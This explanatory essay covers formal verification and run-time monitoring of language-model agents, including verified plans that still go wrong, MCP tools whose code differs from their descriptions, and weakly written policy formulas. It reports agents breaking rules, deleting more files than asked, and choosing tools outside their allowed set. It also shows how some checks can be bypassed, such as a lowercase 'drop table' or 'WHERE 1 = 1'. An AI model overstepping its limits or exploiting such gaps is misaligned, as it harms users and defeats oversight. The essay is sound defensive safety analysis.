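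The monitor removed the remaining violations, and tasks that the models had completed while breaking a rule became successes. For Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 38% to 62% while raw utility stayed at 62%. For GPT-5.4-mini, raw utility also rose, from 54% to 60%, perhaps because the explanation of why a call was blocked helped the model find the missing step.

The experiment doesn't test the SpecMonitor without a plan, so we can't tell how much of the final result depends on the verified plan. AgentSpec is the closest comparison, because He and colleagues translated their rules into its format. It had a 50% success rate with 8 violations for GPT-5.4-mini, and a 36% success rate with 14 violations for Gemini 3 Flash. Because it allowed these violations, it isn't equivalent to the SpecMonitor alone.

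## When a plan meets its specification and the result is still wrong

Verifying a plan proves that it meets its formal specification, provided that the tools behave as their contracts describe. It does not prove that the specification matches what the user wants, or that the contracts are accurate. An agent can therefore carry out a verified plan and still delete the wrong files.

### Deleting two files by deleting them all

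In an example from Meijer, a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The deletion tool accepts either a file name or a pattern, such as `*.txt` for all text files. One call with `*.txt` makes a shorter plan than two separate deletions, so the language model chooses it. The two postconditions are:

- For the tool: no file that matches the pattern exists.
- For the plan: neither foo.txt nor bar.txt exists.

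Both names match `*.txt`, so the tool's postcondition implies the plan's, and the proof succeeds. Meijer blames the missing frame condition rather than the model, which did what the specification required.

The missing condition can also make the checker reject a correct plan. Suppose the checker, like KeY, assumes that a tool may change anything its contract doesn't restrict. The careful plan deletes foo.txt and then bar.txt, but the tool's contract doesn't rule out the second call restoring foo.txt. The checker therefore rejects the careful plan and accepts the one that deletes every text file.

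Meijer adds a frame condition to the tool's contract, under which a file that doesn't match the pattern exists after the call if and only if it existed before. He writes that the `*.txt` plan then fails to verify, but it would pass, because the tool's contract still implies that foo.txt and bar.txt are gone. The plan's postcondition also needs a frame condition, requiring every other file to exist afterwards if and only if it existed before.

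| Where the frame condition appears | Delete foo.txt, then bar.txt | Delete `*.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Rejected | Accepted |
| Tool's contract only | Accepted | Accepted |
| Plan's postcondition only | Rejected | Rejected |
| Both | Accepted | Rejected |

With both conditions in place, any folder that also contains notes.txt is a counterexample to the `*.txt` plan. Working backwards from the postcondition shows that the plan's weakest precondition is that the folder contains no other text files. The agent can test this by listing the folder before it deletes anything.

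### How much "nothing else changes" can cover

The new frame condition covers only files, but deleting a file also frees disk space and may break a program that needs it. The checker can't detect the change in disk space unless the state includes it, and then any plan that deletes a file violates "nothing else changes". Somebody has to decide which changes to allow. The same is true for the warehouse robot, which can't move a box without using charge.

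*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes this as a general difficulty in specifying tasks. A designer usually wants a task done "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", which are hard to write out in full. In an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), an agent is allowed to break eggs but not a vase. An explicit list of things to avoid works if the designer knows exactly what belongs on it, but according to the paper, this is too inflexible as a general rule.

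Planners can follow such a list once somebody has written it. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study planning with a formula that must stay false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during search which states inevitably lead to a violation.

The alternative is to look for the plan that changes the least. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state that the goal doesn't specify. A planner that minimises the number of side effects would delete foo.txt and bar.txt separately whenever the folder contained another text file, without anyone having to write a frame condition for the plan.

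Counting the changes a plan makes treats them all as equally bad. If a robot can reach a shelf either by opening three doors or by knocking over one vase, knocking over the vase scores better because it is only one change. Klassen and colleagues let the designer give some changes more weight, but then the designer has to know which ones matter.

They also propose checking whether other agents can still reach their goals afterwards, a measure that depends less on the domain. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a plan that uses this ability blocks only one goal, although the raccoon has to take a different path than it had planned.

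Dynamic logic can express this requirement. If m is a free choice among the beaver's possible moves, the formula is

[truck's plan]⟨m∗⟩(the beaver is at the tree).

It means that after every run of the truck's plan, the beaver has some way to reach the tree. The designer still has to list the future goals that the plan should keep possible.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, have tried to reduce this work. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to perform future tasks. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli report that an agent avoided many side effects when it preserved its ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal. These methods make damage less likely, but they don't set a limit that a verifier could check,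 and even the plan with the fewest side effects may do something unacceptable.

Other people's actions cause a further problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent penalized for every change would also resist changes made by others. Klassen and colleagues note that classical planning hides this difficulty because it assumes that nobody else acts. If a colleague deleted notes.txt from a shared folder while the agent was working, comparing the folder before and after would show a violation of the plan's frame condition, even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

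All these methods can consider only changes that the state describes. Klassen and colleagues point out that people usually design planning domains by hand for a particular task, often without the symbols to represent side effects. A domain that records only where the blocks are can't represent a broken block. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider incomplete models inevitable for systems operating in the open world.

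### When a tool does not match its contract

Suppose the contract for charge guarantees b = 100, but the battery is worn and never gets above 15. Plan A starts at b = 12. The robot charges to 15, carries its box and ends with b = 5, although the proof guaranteed at least 10. The proof's reasoning is correct, but it relies on the false premise that charging brings b to 100. He and colleagues list as one of SOTERIA's assumptions that the real tool must satisfy its postcondition whenever its precondition holds.

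The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard through which language models find and call tools. The model sees a tool's name, inputs and English description, but not its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the tools. A small fraction of the servers accounted for most of the inconsistencies.

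The tools could be inconsistent in two ways:

- **Wrong function.** A tool that promises to search local and cloud files may search only local ones. Such exaggerated claims were especially common.
- **Undeclared side effects.** In one example, a weather tool returns the forecast but also stores the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

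The 9.93% is an estimate because a language model made the comparisons. Shi and colleagues had the model check for agreement and disagreement separately, then resolve any conflict between its two answers.

These descriptions are in English, but their errors can carry over to formal contracts drafted from such text, as SOTERIA's are. If the documentation omits a side effect, a reviewer who compares the contract only with the documentation will not notice the omission.

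A run-time check can catch some false contracts. When SOTERIA's monitor finds a false postcondition and stops the run, it can't undo what the tool did, but it prevents later steps that rely on the result, such as a refund after a failed cancellation. Meijer lists avoiding rollbacks as an advantage of verifying workflows in advance, but this too depends on the contracts being true.

The monitor would miss the weather tool's side effects. In SOTERIA, a tool's postcondition refers only to the call's inputs and output, and the forecast itself may be correct. To detect a stored query, the monitor would need access to where the tool stores it.

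Tools can also fail in ways that their contracts don't cover. When a call ends in an error such as a network timeout, SOTERIA returns the error to the language model, which can try again. But a payment that timed out may still have gone through, in which case the second attempt pays twice. Preventing this requires a contract that describes failed calls as well as successful ones.

A self-contradictory contract is more dangerous to the proof than a merely wrong one, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. If a tool's postcondition required a refund to be both above and below $100, the verifier could prove every later requirement. SOTERIA's test for dead branches catches most such contracts, since no state can satisfy a contradictory formula. However, He and colleagues describe this test only for non-terminal stages. It could therefore miss a contradiction in the contract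 of the last tool before "done", and every policy rule at "done" would then pass.

### Steps that a language model carries out

No code determines what a language model will answer, so a verifier has to assume a postcondition for each step the model performs. Lean4Agent and SOTERIA make different assumptions. Lean4Agent assumes only that each step can succeed, written "P implies ⟨step⟩Q". Wang and colleagues justify this by observing that language models usually do well on short tasks. But if a workflow has ten steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole workflow succeeds only about 60% of the time, even though every step satisfies the assumption.

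SOTERIA assumes Q itself but backs the assumption with its run-time test, so the step is in effect "step; Q?". The axioms for sequence and test turn [step; Q?]Q into [step](Q implies Q), which is always true. So as long as the test is accurate, Q holds whenever the plan gets past this step, however unreliable the model is. If the model keeps giving bad answers, the plan halts, which may also be a poor outcome, for example if the agent has already cancelled the customer's old flight and the model was supposed to choose a new one.

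The test can enforce only what Q contains. In He and colleagues' example, the model receives two lists of flights and must choose some with enough seats in the requested cabin. Q requires only that the answer contain at least one flight and that every flight in it have at least as many seats as there are passengers. Because Q doesn't refer to the cabin or the two lists, a flight that the model invented would pass if its invented seat count were high enough.

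In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated how often real programs enforce the conditions they need. They studied 496 places where a program calls a language model, in 40 popular open-source agent systems totalling 13.4 million lines of code. For each place, one language-model agent wrote the contract the call needs from a description of the call's purpose, without seeing the code. Another agent extracted the contract the code implements, without seeing the first contract. A third agent compared the two contracts, and three of the researchers reviewed the results.

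The needed contracts contained 2,699 constraints:

| How the program handles the constraint | Share |
|---|---|
| Enforces it fully | 37% |
| Enforces it only for some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| Has nothing that corresponds to it | 15% |
| Allows what the constraint forbids | 5% |
| Enforces it too late or too weakly | 4% |

Weng and colleagues separately counted 5,017 constraints that the programs did contain. The programs checked 70.5% of these in code and enforced another 7.6% by withholding a capability, such as by not giving the model a certain tool. The remaining 22% or so appeared only in the prompt, as requests to the model. They included 268 constraints on the form of a reply, such as the maximum length of a list, which code could easily have checked.

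A program can contain many checks and still lack the necessary ones. At 82% of the call sites, code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met their whole contract. The research agent STORM, for example, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and answer "Yes." or "No.". It rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case.

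Weng and colleagues reconstructed the needed contracts, and other analysts might have included different constraints. Many of the gaps are also harmless. Of 1,697 gaps, they found a possible route to a harmful effect for only 290, and in 114 of these the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed the route. They traced the 114 gaps to 60 underlying faults and triggered 38 of them. In one case, without any attack, the agent JARVIS in all five runs chose a tool that was not among its candidates. Enforcing the missing constraints in code stopped the original failure in all 38 cases and completely fixed 23 of the faults.

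### From English rules to formulas

Somebody also has to translate the user's wishes into formulas, and language models now do much of this work. Their error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. GPT-4o mistranslated about three-quarters of whole planning problems in the benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, whereas about 2.5% of the individual predicates in Lean4Agent's contracts were wrong.

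The tasks and models were different, but it also matters whether errors are counted per predicate or per specification. If each predicate independently has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, a specification with 50 predicates has about a 28% chance of being entirely correct. Some errors may not affect the result, and Lean4Agent's did not.

He and colleagues don't report how many rules they corrected or added during SOTERIA's audit. Some of the formulas in their published list still differ from the rules they represent:

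| Written rule | What the printed formula requires | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | The amount is either $100 or $50 per passenger | $100 per passenger passes for a delayed flight |
| No query may drop a database table | The query does not contain "DROP TABLE" | The same command in lower case passes |
| Database deletions must include a condition | A query with "DELETE" also contains "WHERE" | "DELETE FROM orders WHERE 1 = 1" passes and deletes every order |
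| No deleting important files from the terminal | The command does not contain both "rm" and an ending such as ".csv" | "python transform.py data.csv" fails, because "transform" contains "rm" |

The appendix abbreviates its formulas, so the program may implement some of them more accurately. As printed, the first three are too weak. Another airline rule requires the agent to check that the flight was cancelled or delayed, but doesn't make the amount depend on which happened. A customer with three passengers on a delayed flight could therefore receive $300 instead of $150. The last formula is too strict because it blocks a harmless command. Rules like this might be one reason two models completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with SOTERIA than without it.

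### Can inspection solve the problem?

Defenders of formal specifications can reply that people can inspect, reuse and repair a written formula. An airline that handles thousands of cancellations can justify spending a few hours on SOTERIA's 24 formulas, and each correction applies to all later requests.

The compensation rule supports this reply, because anyone who reads its formula can see that it doesn't connect the amount to the flight's status. No similar inspection could establish how a language model will apply the English rule. But checking clause by clause that every rule has a formula wouldn't catch this error, because the compensation rule does have a formula, though one with the wrong meaning.

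Reuse spreads errors as well as corrections. Users are likely to complain about a rule that is too strict, because it blocks legitimate work, but a rule that is too weak is harder to notice because the bad plans it allows pass both the verifier and the monitor. To find such errors, people have to compare runs with the original policy or test the formulas on plans they know are wrong. For example, testing a plan that pays $100 per passenger for a delayed flight would expose the error in the compensation rule. Abdulaziz and Lammich took similar precautions when they proved theorems about their definition of a valid plan.

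Reading the formulas can't show whether a tool matches its contract. That requires reading or verifying the tool's code, or testing the tool. For a supplier's web service, testing may be the only option, and the supplier can change the code after the test.

Inspecting a specification is also less worthwhile for a single request than for a permanent policy. "Delete foo.txt and bar.txt" needs its own postcondition and frame condition, which may never be used again. The user could check them, but it would be quicker to read the plan and notice the `*.txt`.
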